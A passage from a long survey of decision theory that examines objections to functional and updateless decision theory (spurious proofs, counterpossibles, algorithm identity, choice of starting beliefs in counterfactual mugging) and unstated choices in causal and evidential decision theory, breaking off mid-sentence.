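The proof method goes wrong when used to evaluate another program's options. Suppose a program always returns Low, and returning High, Med or Low would yield 3, 2 or 1. PA proves that the program doesn't return Med, so there is a spurious proof that Med would yield 3. A search that tries Med before High therefore picks Med as the best action. Modal UDT avoids such proofs about itself because it would act on them, but this program returns Low whatever anyone proves. In a longer version of the paper, Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it counts as an agent.

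The proof method also doesn't extend easily to a predictor who is right 99% of the time, because there may be no proof of what she will do. A version with probabilities would bring back the problem of conditioning on an event with probability zero.

### Are the revised probabilities still probabilities?

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, objects to its suppositions. He starts with proof by contradiction, the one case where mathematicians suppose something impossible, and where they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT's suppositions worked this way, taking both boxes would lead to an empty box and also to a full one. FDT must therefore use some other kind of supposition, and Schwarz knows of no good model of one.

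He also doubts that the revised probabilities are probabilities at all. If a probability function gives some statements probability 1, it must also give probability 1 to whatever follows from them. An agent who supposes that its decision function returns "both boxes" is presumably still certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the function returns "one box". The revised probability function therefore gives probability 1 to the axioms of arithmetic and probability 0 to one of their consequences. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT can use a theorem of James Joyce's, which derives expected utility maximisation from conditions on an agent's preferences and beliefs. This incoherence undermines their claim, because Joyce's theorem assumes that beliefs stay coherent under supposition.

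This objection doesn't affect the Newcomb calculation. Its model has only a few variables, none of them an axiom of arithmetic, and the probabilities still behave properly after the agent sets F. A problem arises when the model also contains the mathematics from which the agent could work out F. Someone then has to decide which parts of mathematics change along with F, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave that decision to G.

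Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant, thinks logical induction is part of the answer. This method assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities needn't respect every logical consequence, so they can describe an agent that knows the axioms and is unsure of its own output. But Demski concedes that so far the method has produced only a form of conditioning closer in spirit to EDT. It handles uncertainty about F but doesn't supply the arrows that FDT needs.

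Schwarz also asks whether FDT's answers to other problems stay the same when the agent supposes that FDT had recommended a different act in this one. If they don't, the agent might choose an act because of what it would gain from a different act in a different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares hold the other outputs fixed in their worked examples. With transparent boxes, for instance, q stays the same whatever the agent would do on seeing a full box. But they don't make this a rule, and the formula allows a modeller to draw an arrow between two outputs.

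FDT's recommendation in one of Schwarz's cases depends on this choice. Someone knows that having children would make her miserable, but she would rather exist in misery than not exist. She believes that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Schwarz reasons that if FDT recommended against having children, she probably wouldn't exist, so FDT recommends having them. This follows if her decision and her father's are outputs of the same function. But her father had different beliefs, so on the strict reading of F his decision has a different variable. If no arrow joins the two variables, FDT recommends against having children.

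Schwarz also wonders why the supposition has to be impossible. The agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes one box, which could have been true. This works well in Newcomb's problem, because a predictor who had examined a different kind of agent would have made a different prediction. It works less well for twins, whose choices FDT was supposed to link, because if one twin had been a different kind of agent, the other might not have been.

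### Predictors that never run the agent's algorithm

William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), points out that most ways of predicting someone's choice involve nothing like running the person's decision algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, the predictor might only check nationality. She might instead know what the person did last time, or have painted a box in the person's favourite colour. On what MacAskill considers the natural reading, FDT treats such links as mere statistical correlation and recommends taking both boxes. Its supporters could reply that the prediction still depends on the decision in the required sense. But FDT, which MacAskill calls "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note", gives no account of that sense, so nobody can check the reply.

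Several people replied that taking both boxes is right when the predictor goes by nationality, since taking only one box can't make anyone Scottish. Demski was willing to accept this too, and suggested that some problems are Newcomb problems for EDT but not for FDT. That position is consistent, but he also explored another. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it affects how they choose. If one of those readers had chosen differently, perhaps the others would have too. Demski thought this link might be too weak to change the prediction.

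With the usual payoffs, however, even a very weak link is enough to justify one-boxing. One-boxing gives up $1,000 for a better chance of $1,000,000, so it pays whenever the agent's output changes the chance of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points. Two modellers can therefore agree on every statistic about Scots and still recommend different choices. One who thinks nationality has nothing to do with the agent's algorithm will tell it to take both boxes, while one who thinks there is a one in 500 chance that the fairy tale tips the prediction will tell it to take one.

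Demski also admitted that simple formal versions of FDT take both boxes more often than he would like, especially when the agent can work out the prediction for itself. Soares and Fallenstein describe a related game, which they credit to Slepnev. A person and a program each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The person has heard that the program is a superb predictor, so she writes 9 and expects it to write 1. The program proves that she will write 9, and writes 1. She has predicted the program correctly without running any of its code, and the program treats her number as something its own choice can't affect.

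MacAskill adds that there is no sharp line between a lesion and a predictor. In a series of physical processes, each slightly more like a reasoning agent than the last, FDT must at some point switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one. A commenter who worked at MIRI answered that every theory that picks the best option has such jumps, as when a traveller switches hotels because one price rises slightly above the other. This shows that a jump is not in itself an objection, but the traveller can read the prices, and nobody has said what to measure in the series of processes. The same commenter thought the whole difficulty was translating the English description into the graph, which concedes much of MacAskill's point.

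### Two calculators and one opaque box

MacAskill's main argument about algorithms compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign country. The two are physically identical, except that the foreign one shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so the two run different algorithms. If the foreign convention is the opposite of ours, they run the same algorithm and write the answers differently. MacAskill concludes that there are only two physical processes, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how someone interprets their symbols.

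Newcomb's problem can include the same difference. Suppose an agent's program prints "+" to take one box and "−" to take both. The predictor has run a translated copy that prints "−" whenever the original would print "+", and vice versa. She knows about the translation, so she fills the opaque box if the copy prints "−". A fault in her equipment makes her wrong 1% of the time.

Two programmers now apply the FDT formula. The first counts programs as computing the same function if they differ only in their labels, so she draws an arrow from F to the copy's output. The second uses the mathematical definition, under which functions with different outputs are different functions, so he gives the copy its own variable, with no arrow from F, and assigns a fixed probability p to the box being full.

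| | Labels don't matter | Labels matter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a full box if F is "one box" | 99% | p |
| Chance of a full box if F is "both boxes" | 1% | p |
| Value of one box | $990,000 | p × $1,000,000 |
| Value of both boxes | $11,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Advice | Take one box | Take both boxes |

Her agent averages $990,000 and his averages $11,000. She is surely closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares intended, since they wanted FDT to recommend one-boxing against reliable predictors who model the agent. But he can point to their definition, which requires two systems to compute the same function. Most of this gap is a declared placeholder, because they say that someone must supply G. They don't mention that the modeller needs a view about which systems compute the same function before drawing any arrows, because the choice of variables depends on it.

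One reply to MacAskill is that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a fixed translation turns each one's answers into the other's. On this view, an agent should use whichever translation matters for the problem at hand, just as it would if a French simulation printed "une boîte" instead of "one box". This deals well with the minus signs, but it is too permissive as a general test. Some translation will match any single output to any other, so the test has to compare more than the final answers.

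A reader of the 2026 essay discussed below proposed the philosopher David Chalmers's account of computation, which the reader thought would count the calculators as one algorithm with different labels. On this account, a physical system runs a computation if its parts affect one another in the way the computation's formal structure requires. This rules out most accidental matches, but it may also rule out matches that FDT needs, including the one between the agent and the predictor in Newcomb's problem, which FDT was meant to solve. Programs that reach the same answers by different routes have different internal structures. Yudkowsky and Soares allow their calculators to differ in design, and their predictor understands the agent without copying how it works.

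MacAskill worries that a loose test would count too many processes as running the agent's algorithm. If some process in the US economy matched the algorithm under a suitable translation, then supposing that the algorithm gave a different output would mean supposing a different economy as well as a different prediction. Demski agreed that a good account of computation must not have this result, and called the problem one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

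### The claim that FDT gives no verdicts

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a blog essay from June 2026, goes further than MacAskill and argues that FDT gives no verdict in any real situation or standard thought experiment. If the predictor runs an algorithm, it is presumably somewhat different from the agent's. To apply FDT, we would have to know what the predictor's algorithm would return in an impossible world where the agent's algorithm returned something different from what it actually returns, and the essay argues that there is no fact about that. A footnote makes an exception for algorithms whose outputs always match.

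The essay also considers an obvious repair, which is to ask how rich the agent would expect to be if it learned that its algorithm takes one box. Suppose a gene makes people likely to take both boxes, and the predictor checks only for the gene. An agent who learned that its algorithm takes one box would expect not to have the gene, and so would expect a full box. The repaired theory therefore recommends taking one box, as EDT does, even though FDT was supposed to ignore such correlations.

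The author then tries restricting the repair to links between algorithms, so that a lesion no longer counts. But if we add an algorithm that checks for the lesion and then damages the person's health, the repaired theory again recommends against smoking. On this argument, FDT still needs a measure of how closely two algorithms are related that isn't just how often their outputs agree, and the author can't see what that measure would be.

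The best answer from FDT's defenders is that the agent can deduce the link instead of estimating it. One of them imagined a Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent sits in a red room and its twin sits in a blue one. The agent's program is in the language C, and the twin's is in an invented language that swaps capital and small letters. The agent assumes that its own program returns "cooperate" and reasons in three steps:

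1. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout the calculation gives another valid calculation, so the program would also cooperate in a blue room.
2. Translating a program from one language to the other never changes what it does, so the twin also cooperates.
3. By the same reasoning, if the agent defects, so does the twin. Cooperating is better, so the agent cooperates.

This gives a definite verdict for two programs that aren't identical, without using statistics, and it answers the question about foreign programming languages for cases this simple. It refutes the claim that FDT's approach can never settle cases beyond exact copies, although the essay's footnote might cover these twins, since their outputs always match.

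It also has limits. It is a form of the proof-based method, so it needs protection against spurious proofs. It works only if someone can prove that the colours make no difference to the program. In Dai's game with two letters, swapping the numbers 1 and 2 in the same way would show that both copies give the same letter, and that prediction makes every option worth nothing. Above all, an agent facing a human predictor who has been right 99% of the time has no code to reason about.

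A defender could reply that an agent uncertain about what makes two algorithms the same can still take one box. Suppose the agent gives probability r to the hypothesis that the prediction follows its function, with 99% accuracy, and otherwise treats the box's contents as fixed. One-boxing is then better if r × $980,000 is more than $1,000, or r is above about 0.1%. The essay, however, uses smaller prizes, with $2,000 in the uncertain box and $1,000 in the other, and there r has to be above 51%. The reply also assumes that there is a fact about whether the prediction follows the function. If there isn't, it isn't clear what r is the probability of.

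A further puzzle in the essay is less convincing. An agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against someone who was psychologically identical to it until the game began, and who defects. If their algorithms differ, the agent should defect too, but then both have done the same thing, which suggests that they share an algorithm and that the agent should cooperate. This reasoning is circular only if we judge whether two algorithms are the same by what they do in this game. If we judge by how the two players worked beforehand, and both are deterministic and receive equivalent inputs, one can't defect while the other cooperates. The essay's question about how similar two players have to be is more convincing, since its author's ordinary twin is only roughly like him.

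### Do other theories have the same problem?

Defenders of FDT often reply that CDT needs impossible suppositions too. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the case for two-boxing to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. Schwarz rejects this description of CDT. When he asks what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines that the person's decision function also returns "one box". He adds that the usual versions of CDT don't use impossible propositions to evaluate ordinary options.

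For a program with known source code, Schwarz's version seems to run into the impossibility again, since the function can't return anything other than what it does. But a causal decision theorist can suppose that the machine's arm takes one box because a circuit misfires. This is unlikely, and perhaps a strange way to evaluate a choice, but it is possible, just as a broken calculator can show 3159. CDT can therefore avoid counterpossibles, while FDT can't because it is about the function itself.

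Demski suggested more generally that if physics is mathematics, then supposing that a physical event had gone differently means supposing that some mathematical fact was different. Another commenter objected that the equations for a physical system clearly determine what would happen if someone suddenly changed its state, even though the change breaks the laws of physics. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument.

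He also doubted that causal links are easier to learn than logical ones. A robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself might find it more natural to conclude that it controls the simulation than that the two are causally separate. One defender of FDT made a similar point against the 2026 essay, arguing that Pearl's account of causation is itself circular because it explains causes through interventions without saying what an intervention fundamentally is. This objection has some force, but experimenters can at least carry out interventions. They can decide who gets a drug by tossing a coin, which is impossible for the output of a fixed function. A robot that randomises its own moves learns about the simulation only if both use the same random source.

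Demski answered the charge that FDT is indeterminate by arguing that Bayesians face a similar problem, since their theory doesn't specify which probability distribution correctly represents a problem. He suggested that an agent could treat logical counterfactuals as subjective in the same way, but admitted that more indeterminacy is still worse than less. FDT is much more indeterminate than CDT or EDT in Newcomb's problem. CDT (with the usual graph) and EDT give their usual advice under almost any beliefs that fit the story, while FDT's advice changes when a modeller adds or removes a single arrow. Two modellers who disagree about that arrow may have identical beliefs about everything they could observe.

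Demski's strongest reply is that some theories related to FDT are fully specified. He understood FDT as an umbrella term for a family of theories, and thought its vagueness was partly deliberate. One member of the family is modal UDT, whose choices anyone can calculate after fixing its formal system and search order. Modal UDT shows that a theory in the spirit of FDT can give definite answers about deterministic agents. But it doesn't show what the FDT formula recommends because, as Demski acknowledged, it doesn't use graphs. It also requires the predictor to be written as a formula, which specifies in advance how the prediction relates to the agent.

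He preferred to explain UDT with game trees for a single player. A game tree lists the chance events, the points where the player chooses and the payoffs, and it groups the points that the player can't tell apart. The player must do the same thing at every point in a group. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value under the probabilities at the start of the tree, and finding it doesn't require counterpossibles. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's simulation and the real choice go into one group, and the best policy is to take one box. But whoever draws the tree has to decide to group them. With the copy that prints opposite signs, that person faces the same question as the two programmers, and has to answer it before drawing the tree.

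## From which starting beliefs does an updateless agent judge its policies?

Anyone who draws one of Demski's game trees must also choose the probabilities at its start. For an agent that updates, a poor starting guess usually matters less as evidence comes in. An updateless agent also responds to evidence, since its policy can assign different actions to different observations. In Dai's urn example, it makes the same predictions as an updating agent. But it never uses the evidence to change how much weight it gives each branch of the tree. When the payoff in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another, the starting probabilities can determine which policy it chooses, however much evidence it has seen.

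### How likely was tails?

The standard example is the coin game from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). In Dai's version, the predictor asks for $100 on heads and pays $10,000 on tails if the agent would have paid. Let p be the probability of tails in the agent's starting beliefs. Compared with refusing, a policy of paying is worth

10,000p − 100(1 − p) = 10,100p − 100 dollars.

If p is 0.5, paying is worth $4,950 and the agent pays. If the agent's starting beliefs nearly rule out tails, with p at 0.001, paying is worth −$89.90 and the agent refuses. The break-even point is 1 in 101. Two such agents can see the same coin land heads, agree about everything that has happened since the toss, and still act differently. Seeing more evidence won't make them act the same way.

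*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the 0.5 probability of heads comes from. The agent gets it from the predictor's announcement, so it has to accept that the coin was fair but set aside that it landed heads. Nesov also allows the coin to be deterministic and to land the same way in nearly every possible world. The 0.5 is then the probability an agent would assign if it knew the rules of the game but not the result, rather than the share of worlds where the coin lands heads.

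A commenter showed how much depends on picking exactly that state of knowledge by imagining a second predictor, Nomega, who asks for nothing and pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the first predictor. The table compares three sets of starting beliefs.

| What the agent believes when it ranks its policies | Value of paying, compared with refusing | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| It will meet one of the two predictors, with even chances | −$2,525 | Refuse |
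| It has met the first predictor, and the coin could be either way up | $4,950 | Pay |
| It has met the first predictor, and the coin landed heads | −$100 | Refuse |

An agent that doesn't yet know which predictor it will meet should pay only if it thinks the chance of meeting Nomega is below about 33%. Another commenter got 31% from slightly different payoffs. Someone replied that Nomega hardly matters once the agent has met the first predictor, and someone else objected that an updateless agent isn't supposed to use that fact. A better reply was that the simple story deserves far more weight than one with a hidden second predictor, and that a third predictor who rewards payers is about as likely as Nomega. This seems right to me as a matter of common sense, but it is a claim about what the starting beliefs should be, and the UDT formula doesn't include it.

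Dai acknowledged part of this gap. *Towards a New Decision Theory* gives code for the problem in which the two weights of 0.5 are part of the agent's goal, because Dai treats the weight on each world program as part of what the agent cares about. He calls translating preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs a major open problem. McAllister's formulas have no separate term for starting beliefs, so a programmer has to put them inside the utility function or the mathematical intuition module. Neither Dai nor McAllister explains how much of the builder's knowledge should go in. One programmer could write down a fair coin, as Dai did, and another could write down every world she thought possible before she heard of the predictor. Their agents might treat the predictor differently, though both programmers had followed the text.

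### Games the agent isn't playing

The same thing can happen without a coin. Suppose an updateless agent plays a single Prisoner's Dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. With the payoffs from the last section, the agent gets 3 for defecting and 2 for cooperating, so it seems it should obviously defect.

But suppose that, before it learned who its opponent was, the agent assigned probability r to the rock and 1 − r to an accurate predictor that cooperates only with agents that cooperate with everyone, rocks included. Always cooperating is worth 2. Defecting against the rock gets 3 from the rock and at most 1 from the predictor, so that policy is worth at most 3r + (1 − r). The agent should therefore defect against the rock only if r is above one half. We can't say what UDT does against a rock until someone specifies which other opponents the agent thought it might meet.

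Dai raises a related puzzle in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. Most agents in a population use UDT, a few use CDT, and nobody can tell which is which. Random pairs play the Prisoner's Dilemma. If 10% use CDT, the UDT agents do best by cooperating, since most of their opponents will do the same. They average a payoff of 1.8, while the CDT agents defect and average 2.8. If more than half the population used CDT, the UDT agents would do better to defect. Dai doesn't say what to conclude from the CDT agents' success.

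### Preferences about oneself

Dai also points out that UDT "solves" a problem about self-regarding preferences by making them impossible to express. Its utility function takes only execution histories as input, so it can't take into account which person in them is doing the calculating.

Suppose someone copies an agent and lets copy 1 either keep $10 or give $15 to copy 2. A selfish copy 1 keeps the $10. Before the copying, though, a selfish agent with an even chance of becoming either copy would value keeping at $5 and giving at $7.50, so it would want to commit to giving. Dai argues that an agent with such preferences would want to change them on reflection.

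A UDT agent can't have this conflict, because a history in which copy 1 has $10 and copy 2 has nothing has the same utility whichever copy is calculating it. If the programmer writes a utility function that counts only copy 1's money, copy 2 will also try to get money for copy 1. Another programmer, who had read only that the agent should satisfy its preferences, might let the utility function depend on which copy is calculating it, and then copy 1 would keep the $10.

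People seem to care about themselves in particular, and Dai doesn't know how UDT should handle that. He has a similar worry about how likely an observer should think she is to be one person rather than another. In UDT, the rival answers become different preferences, and he asks where those preferences are supposed to come from.

### A digit of pi instead of a coin

An unknown mathematical fact can replace the coin flip. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 because a certain binary digit of pi is 1, and would have paid $10,000 if the digit were 0. An agent that hasn't worked out the digit gives each value an even chance, so paying is again worth $4,950. An agent that has worked it out knows that the world where it collects the $10,000 is impossible. It will pay only if it ranks its policies by the beliefs it had before the calculation.

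It is hard to say how far back the agent's starting beliefs should go. The third binary digit of pi after the point is 1, and few people would hand over $100 because it might have been 0. The trillionth digit feels more like a coin flip. UDT gives no rule for where to draw the line between these cases.

Going back to beliefs that include no mathematics doesn't work either, because the agent needs mathematics to rank its policies. It has to work out what the predictor's program would do, and even what 10,000 × 0.5 is. *Doubts about Updatelessness* records a growing doubt that complete updatelessness is achievable. The doubt arose from considering how a logical inductor, the method from the last section for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematics, would handle this problem if it were given no proofs.

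Learning everything first and deciding afterwards which facts to use doesn't solve the problem either. If that decision depends on the digit, the agent that finds a 1 may stop cooperating with the version of itself that would have found a 0. Otherwise, the agent has already fixed how it will respond, and someone still has to specify which beliefs it used to choose that response.

Defenders of updatelessness answer that information can't harm such an agent, because its policy already covers what to do with it. This is right if the agent has a policy for every fact it might discover, but an agent with limited time has to discover some facts to find a good policy. Critics conclude that there is a range of theories between updating on everything and updating on nothing, and that which facts the agent sets aside is a free parameter. They don't give a value for this parameter.

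### Choosing a policy after a little thought

Demski proposed a compromise in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). His agent runs a logical inductor for n steps before it acts. At an earlier step, f(n), it uses the beliefs it has at that point to choose a policy for how to use its later beliefs. The agent can therefore know the digit of pi when it acts but still follow a policy it chose before it knew the digit.

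Whether the agent pays depends on f, which the programmer chooses. Suppose n is a million and the digit takes 100,000 steps to determine. If f(n) is the square root of n, the agent chooses its policy at step 1,000, when the digit still looks like a coin toss, and pays. If f(n) is half of n, the agent chooses at step 500,000, when it already knows the digit, and refuses.

The agent has to choose late enough for its beliefs to make sense, but before it learns the facts it should set aside. Demski acknowledges that he offers "no guidance" on where that point lies. A commenter suggested that the agent could use an even earlier step, f(f(n)), to decide how to use its beliefs at step f(n), but someone would still have to choose f.

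In one of Demski's examples, the agent even has to set aside the knowledge that it exists. Its creator runs it only if she can predict that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it chooses its policy before it can infer that it exists, it plants the flowers. If it starts with axioms about itself, it may infer its existence before it chooses and see no reason to plant.

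Some problems remain whatever f is. In Troll Bridge, a troll blows up a bridge exactly when the agent is making one of the random experiments it learns from. Demski sketches an argument, using Löb's theorem, that the agent will come to believe crossing is a bad idea and avoid the bridge except when experimenting. A slower-growing f only delays this. Policy selection thus makes a hidden choice explicit as the function f, but the programmer still has to choose f.

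### Revising the starting beliefs

Alternatively, the agent could correct its starting beliefs later. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), consider agents that haven't thought of every possibility. They worry that competition will push AI systems to commit early, since an agent that commits first can force others to adapt to it.

One example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor who foresees her policy and moves first. Alice gets −10 if both dare, −1 if she swerves when the predictor dares, and 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves. An ordinary predictor swerves if Alice's policy is always to dare, but a "crazy" predictor dares whatever her policy is. If Alice's starting probability that the predictor is crazy is c, always daring is worth −10c. Swerving whenever the predictor dares is worth −1, because both kinds of predictor dare against that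 policy. So Alice should adopt the swerving policy if c is above 1/10.

Now suppose that Alice had never thought of crazy predictors and had committed to always daring. When she sees the predictor dare, she realizes that it might be crazy. A closed-minded agent keeps its commitment, while an open-minded agent asks what probability it should have given crazy predictors at the outset and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. If an open-minded Alice gives the two types equal prior probability, c is 1/2 and she swerves. If she thinks about how predictors come to exist and settles on 1/20, she keeps daring.

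Macé and colleagues treat the theory that supplies c as an input to their model. They discuss a popular rule for revising beliefs that preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities but doesn't determine the probability of a new one. They therefore name the parameter but don't specify it.

Their repair introduces another choice. An ordinary predictor who knows that Alice is open-minded can dare solely to make her think of crazy predictors. She then swerves and gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't guarantee both that it will follow the best policy by its revised starting beliefs and that it will avoid this kind of exploitation. They define a version for each aim and prefer the one that follows the best policy.

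Demski defends a broader form of open-mindedness in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). He imagines a predictor who returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, the predictor would have paid $10,000 every week. Each payment is as good a deal as the first according to the agent's starting beliefs, so a UDT agent pays forever. Demski suspects that many people would feel foolish by the hundredth week.

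Demski thinks the deeper trouble is that a UDT agent may never learn which problem it faces. An agent needs broad starting beliefs to learn, and broad beliefs include strange worlds. In one of these, lizards reward anyone whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth. Demski gives this world a 50% chance, but a much smaller chance is enough. If the reward is $1,000,000 and the chance is 0.5%, the lizards add $5,000 to the expected value of refusing. Paying on Earth adds only 0.995 × $4,950, or about $4,925. The agent therefore refuses, even after it has overwhelming evidence that it is on Earth. Anyone who says that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging is assuming that the starting beliefs include no world like the lizards' one.

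Demski suggests a requirement called Eventual Learning, under which the agent may delay updating on an observation but must eventually update, so it stops paying for the old coin toss. He doesn't specify the delay. An agent that updates immediately meets the requirement but isn't updateless, so he wants a delay long enough for the agent to learn to pay when each mugging uses a new coin. If one programmer chooses a delay of one year and another chooses ten, their agents lose about $5,200 and $52,000 before they stop paying.

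He also sketches a scheme in which possible worlds bargain over their weights, which might limit the lizards' influence. But he admits that it doesn't easily apply to a single counterfactual mugging, because the world where the agent pays gets nothing in return.

The usual objection to updating, even after a delay, is that the agent would want to rewrite itself to prevent the update. Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no proof that a UDT agent would leave its own code unchanged. In 2025, Demski and colleagues sketched results about whether an agent would keep its decision procedure, but a builder would still need a way to choose the agent's starting beliefs.

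### Which earlier self should decide?

Diffractor (2024), in *UDT1.01*, a series of posts on a version of UDT for agents with limited computing power, comes closest to removing the parameter. In the first post, Diffractor complains that UDT1.1 needs a huge amount of information about its environment, which people put into the problem description without explaining where it came from. An agent that has to learn this information will disagree with its earlier selves about what its actions affect. In *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, Diffractor proposes a rule for whose beliefs to use:

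- For effects on the future, the agent uses its current beliefs.
- For effects on its past, such as a predictor's response to a forecast, it uses the beliefs of the past self that expected the decision to affect it.
- For effects on branches that didn't happen, it uses the beliefs of its latest past self that didn't know which branch it would be in.

Under this approach, the agent in counterfactual mugging uses the beliefs it held just before it learned how the coin landed. At that point it knew the rules and thought heads and tails equally likely, so it pays. Diffractor argues that a later self would no longer care about the tails branch, while a much earlier self would prefer to wait and decide with more information. The agent can't consult a self that saw a different digit of pi, because there is no objective fact about what it would have believed if pi had been different.

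The rule is harder to apply if the agent worked out the digit years before it heard of the game. The most recent version of the agent that didn't know the digit had never considered the predictor's offer. In the fifth post, Diffractor says that the agent must be able to derive sensible answers to new questions from its past self's beliefs, instead of looking them up in a finished list. Someone still has to specify how to derive those answers.

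Diffractor's rule therefore removes the need to choose an earlier self in simple cases, but it relies on strong assumptions, and Diffractor admits to being "still sorta confused" about when an agent should defer to its past. Diffractor also hadn't got the method to work with a logical inductor. Diffractor planned ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but at the end of 2025 the series page listed only five.

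## Do older decision theories leave choices unstated too?

CDT and EDT are decades older than updateless decision theory, and far more people have examined them, but both still leave choices to whoever applies them. So does AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Two programmers implementing any one of the three can make different choices and build agents that act differently.

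### What an act would cause

In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow compares three formulas for CDT. In each, P stands for the agent's degrees of belief and V for how much the agent values something.

| Who proposed it | Value of act A |
|---|---|
| Stalnaker; Gibbard and Harper | Σ P(if the agent did A, O would result) · V(O), summed over outcomes O |
| Lewis; Skyrms | Σ P(K) · V(A and K), summed over hypotheses K |
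| Sobel; Joyce | Σ Pᴬ(W) · V(W), summed over possible worlds W |

For David Lewis, K is a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its act. For Brian Skyrms, it is a full list of the relevant factors the agent can't influence. Pᴬ comes from imaging, which moves each world's probability to worlds where the agent does A.

Lewis wrote in 1981 that causal decision theorists share one idea and "differ mainly on matters of emphasis and formulation". Armendt counted four versions of the theory and thought their differences were philosophically significant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions give the same advice when a case meets their background assumptions, as Newcomb's problem does.

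Gallow describes a case that doesn't meet these conditions. An agent can pay $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads, so an agent that takes the bet loses either $99 or $100. Suppose there is no fact about how the coin would land if the agent took the bet. Then neither "if the agent took the bet, it would lose $99" nor "if the agent took the bet, it would lose $100" is true. An agent that knows this gives both sentences probability zero. The first formula then gives the bet a value of $0, the same as refusing, so it permits the agent to take the bet. Lewis's formula requires only a fact about the chances. If the coin is fair, it gives the bet a value of −$99.50.

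The second and third formulas can disagree when the agent has evidence from the future. Suppose a bet on a fair coin costs $6 and pays $10 on heads, and a reliable crystal ball has made the agent 99% sure of heads. Lewis's formula uses the agent's probabilities given A and K, so the bet is worth 0.99 × $10 − $6 = $3.90. On the reading that usually makes the two formulas agree, imaging follows the objective chances, so the bet is worth 0.5 × $10 − $6 = −$1. *Decision and foreknowledge* quotes Lewis calling such cases "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems".

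James Joyce doubts that there is always a fact even about the chances. Suppose someone had one more child than she ever actually has. Joyce thinks there is no fact about how likely that child would be to become a dentist. His version limits the probability that imaging can assign, but when there are no facts about the chances, the limits are 0 and 1, so the modeller can use any probability.

### Changing the laws or changing the past

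CDT must also specify how to interpret "if the agent did A". Gallow points out that when someone has taken both boxes in Newcomb's problem, it can sound true that if she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would be a millionaire. It can also sound true that if she had taken one box, the predictor would still have expected her to take both, so she would have got nothing. The first formula recommends one box on the first reading and both boxes on the second. Causal decision theorists specify the second reading, which holds fixed everything except the act and whatever it causally influences.

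This isn't enough if the laws of nature are deterministic, because the past and the laws then together determine the act. Nobody can hold both fixed and suppose that the agent acts differently. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* explains that, on the standard theory of such suppositions, either the laws would be violated or the distant past would be different. Lewis allowed a small violation of the laws just before the act, while the philosopher Cian Dorr lets the past vary instead.

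In *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, Schwarz uses an example of Dorr's to show how this can affect a theory's advice. Frank has devoted his life to defending a deterministic theory, which is true, and he would hate to have defended a falsehood. He would like to give $1,000 to charity but is fairly sure he won't. On Lewis's reading, if Frank gave the money, his theory would be false, so Gibbard and Harper's formula tells him to keep it. On Dorr's reading, the theory would still be true, so Frank can give the money away. But Dorr's reading causes the same trouble for someone who has devoted his life to a precise claim about the past.

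Gallow discusses a version by the philosopher Brian Hedden that involves money. An agent must choose between two bets on Q, the proposition that the initial state of the universe and the laws together determine that the agent takes bet A. The agent is almost certain that the laws are deterministic.

| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Win $1 | Lose $10 |
| Bet B | Win $10 | Lose $1 |

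If the agent takes bet A, Q is almost certainly true and the agent wins $1. If it takes bet B, Q is false and it loses $1. An agent that lets the past vary gives the bets these values and takes A. An agent that uses Lewis's small violations doesn't think its choice controls what A would pay. If it thinks it will take A with probability p, it values A at p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10 dollars and B at −$1, so it prefers A only if p is above 9/11. If p starts at one half, it values A at −$4.50, takes B and loses $1.

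*Causal Decision Theory is false* uses a similar pair of bets about the state of the world yesterday to argue against CDT. Gallow is less worried, because an agent that is confident it will take B, and that it can't control the payoffs, is also confident that A would pay $9 less.

The choice of how to analyze causal influence is closer to a declared placeholder than to an undeclared parameter. Gallow shows that Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce deliberately left it open so that people with different accounts of causation could share a theory. Skyrms wrote that causal decision theorists disagree about exactly this analysis. But a reader couldn't easily tell from the formulas which decisions would depend on it. For example, the philosopher Arif Ahmed published his bets on the laws of nature in 2013, more than thirty years after Gibbard and Harper's paper.

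### Evidence from the next action or the whole policy

The usual EDT formula covers a single choice. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, tried to extend it to an agent that acts repeatedly and observes something after each action. They found two natural ways to do this. Let h be the history so far, a the next action, e the next observation and u(e) its utility. Let π be the policy the agent will follow afterwards. The value of taking a and then following π is either

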